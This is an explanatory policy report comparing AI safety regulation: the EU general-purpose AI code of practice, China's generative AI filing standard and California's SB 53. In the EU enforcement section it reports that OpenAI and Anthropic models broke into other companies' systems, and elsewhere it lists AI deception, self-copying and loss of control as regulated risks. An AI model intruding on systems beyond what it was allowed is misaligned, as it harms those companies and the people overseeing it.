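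The same companies may later write the detailed standards. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which most brokers that deal with the public have to join. It writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could supply the standard and the penalty that the accord lacks, but its founding members would have a lot of influence over what their competitors had to do.

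The Cato Institute objects that smaller companies will have no say in rules that may eventually govern them. This matters little for now, because the accord doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. But the signatories wrote that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should have such controls, and that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law. Cato suggests that courts could also come to treat the steps as the ordinary standard of care. An outside auditor and an independent board committee are minor expenses for Google but could be a real burden for a new developer with 50 employees. The steps could still be worthwhile, since a small company can also train a dangerous model, but the potential burden is a good reason to hear from small companies before the standards are final.

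## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

A company that does not sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice still has legal duties. It can either meet them in the way the code describes or persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that another way is adequate. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, had no substitute obligations to the government when they stayed out of the White House accord.

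### The duties beneath the code

A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the text of that article of the AI Act as of July 2026, lists the duties of every company that provides such a model. The company must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

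Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most powerful capabilities and could spread widely through the EU, have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the provider must evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests such as red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model against cyberattack.

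These duties are binding but too general to follow without more detail, since no company can tell from the phrase "state of the art" which tests to run. The Act gives providers three ways to show that they comply:

- They can follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.
- Until such a standard appears, they can rely on a code of practice.
- They can show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

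A harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, so regulators must treat a company that follows it as meeting the duties it covers unless they can show otherwise. Relying on the code gives a company less protection. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. According to PYMNTS, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models confirm that signing the code brings no such presumption.

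Suppose a company runs every test the code describes but overlooks a way its model could help a hacker. The Commission could conclude that the assessment was inadequate, although the company's adherence to the code would help its case. If the company had instead followed a harmonised standard on evaluation, the Commission would have to overcome the presumption of conformity before finding a breach.

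The guidelines also define who has these duties. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines. A bank that adapts a developer's chatbot for its own customers therefore has little reason to read the code of practice.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* include breaching the Act, giving misleading information and refusing to let officials evaluate a model. The Commission must first give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

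The Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine, but Article 101 does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company's fine could therefore rise if it broke its commitments or fall if it kept them. The guidelines are more favourable to signatories. According to PYMNTS, they allow the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to "favourably take into account" commitments in the code, but do not require it to do so.

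### How the code was written

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. One working group covered transparency and copyright, and the others wrote the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the group on governance.

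The drafting of the code involved nearly 1,000 participants, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The experts produced three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025, which the Commission had originally expected in May, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. The process was far more open than the drafting of the White House accord.

Verdict reported that the chief executives of companies including Airbus and BNP Paribas urged the EU to pause because they found the rules unclear and feared for Europe's competitiveness. The Commission published the code anyway, and the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

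Companies got more of what they wanted on the details. By the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs had removed numerical performance indicators and told participants not to expect them in the final version, according to the text released by the European Commission (2025). That draft had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has 10. The drop overstates the change, because the drafters moved some requirements instead of deleting them. Independent evaluation, for example, no longer has its own commitment but is still in an appendix.

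Some in industry had also objected to a report every six months and to the access outside evaluators would get. The final text keeps the six-monthly update, but only for a company's most capable models and with several exceptions.

Civil society groups kept the principle of outside testing in the code. The first draft, quoted by The Decoder, required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk, and named the AI Office as a possible tester. The final version still requires independent evaluators, but it adds two exceptions and lets the company choose whom to hire.

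Protection for whistleblowers became weaker in the final code. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The final text lists not retaliating as only one example of a "healthy risk culture", although the EU's whistleblower law still applies.

Civil society groups also failed to get fundamental rights included among the risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess. The code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies consider threats to fundamental rights and democratic processes as part of a wider search for risks. Companies therefore have more room to conclude that their models do not pose these threats.

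### What signatories promise on testing and reporting

The chapter mostly uses "Signatories will", which is a promise rather than an order. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. During development, the signatory runs light tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it does a full risk assessment.

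That assessment includes "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues leave the choice of method open, giving as examples question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps human users. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators can find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what evaluators may need to see, including the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify this to the AI Office.

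Signatories also give some independent evaluators free access after release and promise not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This protection is valuable because researchers often depend on a developer's goodwill to study its models.

A signatory may continue developing or selling a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic signed the code in 2025 and was still on the list in September 2026, months after it dropped the pause pledge in its own policy, so it still has a similar commitment in Europe. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could make them lenient. Unlike Anthropic's old policy, the code lets European officials ask for the criteria and the evidence behind them.

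The main document a signatory sends to the AI Office is the Model Report. The company explains in it why it considers the risks acceptable, what would change that judgment, how it ran each evaluation and what the results were. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials do not have to rely on examples the company picked.

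The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before then, so the code has no approval requirement like the FDA's. A company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim version and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. A company in a hurry to release a model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, as a bank does with its examiners.

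Companies must report serious incidents sooner than they must file most of their other paperwork. The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
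| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The AI Act itself requires only reporting "without undue delay", so companies that sign the code give up much of their room to argue about timing. A company that has not signed could argue that reporting a cyberattack within a week was prompt enough, and the Commission would have to judge that claim on the facts.

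### The same risk on two paths

If two companies are about to release equally capable models that might help criminals break into hospital networks, both must show the Commission that they assessed this risk, even if only one company has signed the code.

| Step | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Includes cyber offence because it is one of the four risks named in the code | Decides which systemic risks the model poses and defends that decision |
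| Describe the harm | Writes scenarios, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's records | Uses any method that supports a proper assessment |
| Test the model | Runs state-of-the-art evaluations and brings in outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Runs state-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial tests; Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators |
| Judge the result | Compares it with measurable capability levels, allowing a safety margin | Chooses its own way of deciding whether it has reduced the risk enough |
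| Inform the AI Office | Sends a Model Report by the release date | Reports its measures and explains how they satisfy the Act |

A company that signs the code has more to do but knows what to produce. One that does not sign might do less work if officials accepted its approach, but it cannot be sure in advance that they will. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code suggests that a non-signatory carry out a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with those in the code.

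In the hospital example, the company might record that it used no outside evaluator and argue that its internal team was independent enough to make up for this. If the Commission agreed, the company would have met its duty without following the code on that point. It would still have had to study the code closely to explain why it departed from it.

A gap analysis is only an example of how a company might explain itself, but officials who check every signatory against the code will find it easiest to judge non-signatories the same way. Airlines that depart from an aviation circular face the same difficulty. The law firm William Fry likewise concluded in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the code had become "something far closer to a baseline" than a voluntary framework.

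The code allows other methods, even for signatories. Samwald and colleagues write that an alternative should be considered for wider use if it is more efficient and its safety results are equal or better. A signatory may also replace many of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same goal. A non-signatory could also quote these passages from the code's own drafters to defend a different approach.

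The Commission has said openly that it will treat signatories and non-signatories differently. It will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which it promises will be more predictable and mean less paperwork, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access so that officials can evaluate their models, because the Commission says it will know less about how they comply.

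That explanation is reasonable, since a regulator needs more information from a company whose methods it does not know. But the extra requests still burden companies that decline to sign a voluntary code. A large developer can probably handle them with a few more lawyers and engineers, while a small one may find it cheaper to sign.

William Fry raised a stronger objection, that promising good faith to signatories who need time to comply could create a "two-tier system". This difference in treatment mattered little in the first year, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules. It could matter more now if officials forgave a signatory for missing a test but fined a non-signatory for missing the same one, because they would be rewarding companies for signing the code rather than for making their models safe.

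### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that the European Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. By September 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, including all the large developers that had signed, and mentioned xAI separately. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and no report describes a penalty for any company that has left the list.

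Google signed the code even though Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the AI Act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe. Much of the pressure to sign came from the Act, whose legal duties would have applied to Google even if it had refused.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission, as quoted by Paul, Weiss, says the code helps companies meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* says the code "imposes extensive obligations".

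Kaplan had a point, because the code is more detailed than Article 55, which sets no five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack and no limit on how long a company can delay an evaluator's publication. But a detailed method for meeting a general duty will always include things the duty does not mention, and Meta was free to propose its own method. His argument would be stronger if the Commission rejected a sound alternative only because it differed from the code.

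Meta has a safety framework that it could offer as evidence. According to the passage METR reproduced in December 2025, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches a critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. At that time the framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so a gap analysis would have shown that loss of control and harmful manipulation were missing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies did not list harmful manipulation either, but by signing the code, both companies promised to assess it.

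xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. The European Commission responded that xAI would have to show by "alternative adequate means" that it met its transparency and copyright duties. The company is therefore a signatory for one set of duties and a non-signatory for the others, which makes it an unusually good test case. If the AI Office sent xAI many more questions about copyright than about safety, the missing signature would be a plausible reason.

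Besides lighter supervision, signing brings membership in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. A company outside the taskforce may learn later than its competitors how officials interpret a vague passage.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the Commission cannot enforce the rules until August 2027, according to Hill.

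OpenAI prepared for enforcement by publicly explaining how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Daws (2026) reported this in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, two days before enforcement began. The explanation shows that OpenAI expected officials to judge it by the code. It is weaker evidence that the code changed OpenAI's testing, because OpenAI had its own framework long before the code existed.

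The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. Under Article 101, a provider can be fined for failing to comply with a request or for giving a misleading answer.

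One set of requests concerned safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

The AI Office asked about outside evaluations, and the requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the code, not Article 55. If the office asked only signatories, it was checking whether they had kept a promise. If it also asked Meta or another non-signatory, it was using the code to assess companies that had rejected it. Without the companies' names, the public cannot tell which happened.

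More than 30 companies received the other set of requests, which concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published the required summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. Arab48 says the 30 or so replies concerned safety and security, which does not match Mondaq's more detailed account. Arab48 also says that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

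The AI Office appears to have chosen these companies because a document that the Act requires was missing and because they had failed to talk to officials. Neither reason depends on whether they had signed the code. Many may be non-signatories, since signatories have more contact with the AI Office, but that would not show that officials targeted them for refusing to sign.

Signing the code does not protect a company from scrutiny either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents. Their models had broken into other companies' systems, which gave officials an obvious reason to question them, so the episode shows little about how the Commission treats signatories in general.

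So far, no public evidence shows that the Commission has treated a non-signatory worse than a signatory in the same position. It has announced no fine under these rules and no decision rejecting a company's alternative method. The MLex journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

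For now, the Act puts more pressure on developers than the code does. Meta has shown that a large developer can refuse to sign, but Meta must still assess risk. The code would become binding in practice if the Commission rejected a sound alternative because it did not match the code, or if the extra requests became so burdensome that companies signed to avoid them. A published decision on a non-signatory's gap analysis would settle much of the question.

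### How the code produces further documents

Even a detailed code leaves companies with questions, which other organisations have begun to answer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a hypothetical developer's framework could look like. METR drew it mainly from the code, and to a lesser extent from Californian law and its own comparison of existing frameworks. Through such a template, companies can adopt ideas that other companies first developed for themselves.

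Under Commitment 8, signatories decide who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Someone must also give the board or a similar body evidence that the company's risk controls are adequate. Article 55 does not mention boards or internal auditors.

The code describes one way to divide responsibility for risk that officials will presume to be enough. A board committee oversees risk, and the executives in charge of research or products manage it. An executive who does not run those areas monitors their work. Another person, such as a chief audit executive, provides assurance with support from "an internal audit function, or equivalent". Companies may choose a different arrangement, but they then have to show that it works. The presumption covers only one measure in the code, so it is much narrower than the one a harmonised standard would give.

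Few frontier developers had much experience of internal audit in this field. Gomez, Buick and colleagues wrote *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) to inform guidance on Commitment 8 of the code. They found little evidence that existing checks covered a developer's governance as a whole, rather than particular models or security systems.

Their paper compares options without prescribing one. Auditors could examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the people who decide whether to release it. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it is expensive and goes out of date quickly as models and attack methods change. Governance reviews cost less and stay useful longer, but they could miss a dangerous ability that the company's own tests failed to find.

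Gomez and colleagues also consider how much company information outsiders should see. Hiring an outside firm for the whole audit makes the audit more independent but exposes more secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists when needed, because the company can then give different people different levels of access. They consider annual, quarterly and continuous audits and favour different frequencies for different risks.

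In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on the same commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It analyses the code's wording and purpose, compares the code with practice in other safety-critical industries, recommends what companies should do first, and includes a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibility. Like the document by Gomez and colleagues, the report exists because companies needed more detail than the code gave them, but the checklist does not show that the report relied on their work.

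Each document is more specific than the one before, although no legislature has added to the duties in the Act. A company could reasonably decide that its existing safety committee is "equivalent" to an internal audit function, but if an official works through the checklist and finds no internal auditor, the company will have to defend that decision item by item.

Signatories have also agreed to interpret the safety chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". They can choose whether to sign again to accept a formal update to the code, but they have no such choice when the AI Office issues guidance. It is unclear whether the October report counts as such guidance, since a published study is not the same as an official position. If the AI Office adopted the checklist as its own, it could change what signatories have to show without asking them to sign anything.

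## China's recommended security standard for generative AI

A developer can release a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to approve it, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public in China generally has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and submit a safety assessment. The national standard for that assessment is officially only a recommendation.

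### From technical document to national standard

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published a first draft of its safety requirements for generative AI services for comment on 11 October 2023. It released the final text on 29 February 2024 as TC260-003, one of its own technical documents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated both versions, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) and *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

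Two government agencies turned that document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. They issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the text in force. The Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean safety or security, so English translations differ.

Many of the companies that have to pass the assessment helped write it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax are among the drafters of the national standard, along with universities, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the police ministry. Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, helped draft TC260-003.

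### What the "T" means

"GB" marks a Chinese national standard, and "/T" marks one that is recommended. Under Article 2 of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017, Lexis China translation), companies must apply mandatory standards, while the state "encourages the adoption of recommended standards".

GB/T 45654's recommended status is a little surprising because, under the market regulator's 2022 rules on national standards, technical requirements that protect life, property or national security should be mandatory. The standard lists content that endangers national security among its main risks, but its text does not explain why the agencies made it a recommendation.

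The "recommended" label may matter less than it appears to. Chen and Liu (2024) argue in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* that even a mandatory standard is not law. It contains technical requirements rather than legal rights and duties, and companies must follow it only because a law requires them to. By the same reasoning, a recommended standard can become hard to avoid if officials rely on it when they apply a law.

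Chinese legislators rarely make a recommended standard binding by explicitly citing it in law. Xi and Liu (2026) reviewed the country's cybersecurity laws and regulations and found that they cite few standards, mostly mandatory ones, and leave out many recommended ones. The rules on generative AI follow this pattern. They came out in July 2023, before TC260 had published its first draft of the standard, and they require a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" without naming a standard.

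### The filing procedure

Those rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that trains a model but does not offer it to the public there is exempt, so the procedure controls access to the market rather than development.

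Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete an assessment and a filing. The Measures do not define the phrase. According to the law firm Han Kun, it had already triggered filing duties for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for synthetic media in 2023.

An earlier draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final Article 17 covers fewer services and does not state that the assessment must come before launch. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) still treats the procedure as a pre-release review and likens it to American pre-release testing, although China's version focuses much more on controlling information.

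The procedure has four main steps:

1. The company assesses its service or hires an outside assessor. Under TC260-003, at least three responsible people must sign an in-house report, including the company's legal representative.
2. It submits the filing through the local cyberspace office.
3. If the filing succeeds, the CAC adds the service to its national list.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number in the product or on its details page.

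An application that only calls a model already on the list goes through a shorter process, registration with the local office. This gives model developers a commercial reason to file, because other companies will want a model that qualifies them for the shorter process.

A company that breaks the Interim Measures faces penalties under existing laws. If those laws don't cover the violation, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Officials can also ask a company to explain its training data and algorithms.

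The standard applies at the first step, where TC260-003 says that a company that files should assess itself by the method in Chapter 9 and submit the report. SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes the document as setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The introduction to GB/T 45654 similarly says that it supports filing, registration and testing, and its scope clause says that regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. A company that files therefore has good reason to expect officials to compare its report with the standard.

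### How the documents treat other methods

Under TC260-003, the assessor marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". A company that achieves the same safety effect in another way must explain its method in detail and prove that it works.

But the explanation goes under "does not conform", and one such mark on a required provision lowers the overall conclusion from "fully met" to "partially met". A company that uses a different but equally good method therefore submits a worse-looking report than a company that followed the text. The document does not specify whether "partially met" is enough for a filing. Provisions worded with "should" do not affect the conclusion.

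The national standard has no rule on equivalent methods and no overall conclusion. Only two percentage limits remain in the main text, a 5 percent ceiling on bad content in a data source and a 90 percent pass rate for the model's answers. The other pass marks and the sizes of the question banks have moved to Appendix B, which is headed "for reference".

On paper, this gives companies more freedom, because an appendix for reference sets no requirements, but the appendix's wording is stricter. TC260-003 recommended that the main question bank "should" have at least 2,000 questions, while CSET's translation of Appendix B uses "shall". A company that wants to run different tests can argue that the appendix is only for reference, but it no longer has a set procedure for explaining those tests and proving that they work.

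### A worked example

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, seven involve other people's rights, and the last two cover inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

To prepare, a company builds three sets of questions:

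- The main bank has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky answers. It needs at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides what the remaining 870 cover.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse covers the first 17 risks.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health.

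The company should update all three every month. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

Suppose a company wants to file a text chatbot that it trained on 20 million items. The results below are invented, but the pass marks come from the version of the standard now in force.

| Check | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site, sampled before collection | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content | 3.8% | Company may collect it |
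| Web forum, sampled before collection | At most 5% | 5.6% | Company must leave it out |
| Manual check of 4,000 training items | At least 96% clean | 148 bad items (96.3% clean) | Pass |
| Automated check of 2 million training items | At least 98% clean | 46,000 bad items (97.7% clean) | Fail |
| Manual check of 1,000 answers | At least 90% free of the 31 risks | 931 (93.1%) | Pass |
| Automated check of 1,000 answers | At least 90% | 912 (91.2%) | Pass |
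| 300 questions it should refuse | At least 95% refused | 291 (97%) | Pass |
| 300 questions it should answer | At most 5% refused | 27 (9%) | Fail |

The company is not penalized for the forum as long as its records show that it left the forum out. The two failures do count, because under Appendix B an item complies only if every expected result is met. The chatbot therefore fails on model output because it refused too many ordinary questions, even though its answers were clean enough. Without the limit on refusing ordinary questions, a developer could pass the refusal test by blocking anything that touched on politics.

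The company could contest the data-filtering failure more easily than the refusal failure. The main text requires companies to filter all training data but sets no 98 percent target, so the company could argue that it met the requirement and missed only a reference figure. The refusals would be harder to defend because the main text also requires the model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to draw out illegal content.

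Because the samples are small, some results depend partly on luck. A model that wrongly refuses 6 percent of ordinary questions in the long run should fail, but it would pass a random test of 300 questions a little more than a quarter of the time. The appendix has no rule against drawing a second sample. The company also writes the questions, so a model that passes 93 percent of an easy bank could be worse than one that passes 89 percent of a hard one. Officials could correct for this by using their own questions, but neither document requires them to.

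### Filings so far

The procedure operates on a large scale, according to the CAC's totals. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) provides the year-end figures, ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) provides those for August, and the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) provides the latest.

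| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures count services and, as ABC Color points out, do not equal the number of models or companies. Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The national standard took effect in November 2025, so it did not noticeably slow filings, though demand for AI services was also growing quickly.

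The totals are weaker evidence about the standard itself, because CAC lists the services that succeeded but doesn't count the applications that officials rejected or sent back. The totals are consistent with officials turning many companies away for missing a pass mark in Appendix B, which would make the standard clearly binding in practice. They are also consistent with officials often accepting "partially met", or a company's own tests, which would leave the standard much closer to its official status as a recommendation.

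By July 2026, a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. The firm's summary does not include how many of them lacked a filing, so the figure does not show whether officials punish companies for skipping the assessment.

Some evidence suggests that filing differs between cities. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30 percent of the national total. The next month, city officials said one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is long enough to matter to a developer that releases several models a year.

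This is the city's own account of its performance, and it does not compare Beijing with other places. Beijing's large share probably reflects where AI companies are based more than how strict its officials are. Still, if guidance from local staff can shorten the wait, companies in provinces with less experienced offices may wait longer for the same approval.

There is even less evidence on how companies and testing firms prepare. A state certification centre and security companies such as Topsec and Qihoo helped draft the national standard. They would be natural candidates to test other companies' models, but being listed as drafters does not show that they do. CSET doubts how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

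### Content risks and catastrophic risks

GB/T 45654 deals mainly with a model's training data and its output to users. Some of the risks it covers are also concerns in the West, including discrimination, privacy and copyright. Others, such as model output about Chinese politics and history, reflect China's tight internet censorship.

TC260-003 went slightly further, recommending in its general provisions that companies watch for long-term risks, be cautious about AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on dangers such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. Frontier developers' safety frameworks cover similar subjects. But the passage included no test or threshold and fell outside the chapters that the assessment scores, and the later national standard omitted it.

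An answer that explained how to make a nerve agent would probably still fail, since the 31 risks include promoting terrorism and endangering people's health. But the scoring is badly suited to such dangers, because a model can give 100 risky answers out of 1,000 and pass. That rate may be tolerable for biased or inaccurate text, but it would be alarming if the answers were working instructions for a weapon. The standard also doesn't test for uplift or for what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

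Later Chinese documents cover dangerous capabilities more fully. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control, but it gives general guidance and doesn't set pass marks for a filing. The government has also issued trial measures on ethics review for AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, institutions mainly review their own work, with outside experts for high-risk cases, and China closely links ethical compliance to algorithm filing and security assessments. That link could eventually bring dangerous capabilities into the filing procedure if officials began asking for evidence about them.

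## American state laws that enforce frameworks and credit standards

Chinese developers prepare to meet pass marks set by a committee. California lets each large developer write its own safety framework, then fines the company if it does not follow it. Texas and Colorado instead give a company a defence against the state if it follows a recognised document, such as one from NIST.

### What SB 53 requires

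Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that he had vetoed a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, after the technology industry objected.

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money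 but falls below the revenue threshold must still publish a short report with each release and report serious incidents.

The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

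Large developers must both publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights, incident response and the risks of using a model inside the company. The first is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

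California's law requires a developer to write about standards but not to adopt any. A developer could probably satisfy this requirement by explaining that it had read NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations and preferred its own methods. But if it writes in its framework, "we follow NIST's guidance when we run automated benchmarks", it has to do so, because the law also requires it to comply with its own framework. It can then be fined for ignoring guidance that it adopted voluntarily.

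California can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large developer fails to follow its framework, publish a required document or report an incident. The same maximum applies to materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can bring these cases. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that members of the public cannot sue a developer for breaking its framework. Employees can, however, sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

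A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must have a framework, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3 percent. The law does not explain how to count violations, so a developer that skips the same test for five models might face one penalty or five.

The legislature's findings are also evidence that the voluntary frameworks influenced the law. The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. Legislators evidently knew about the frameworks and meant to make them compulsory.

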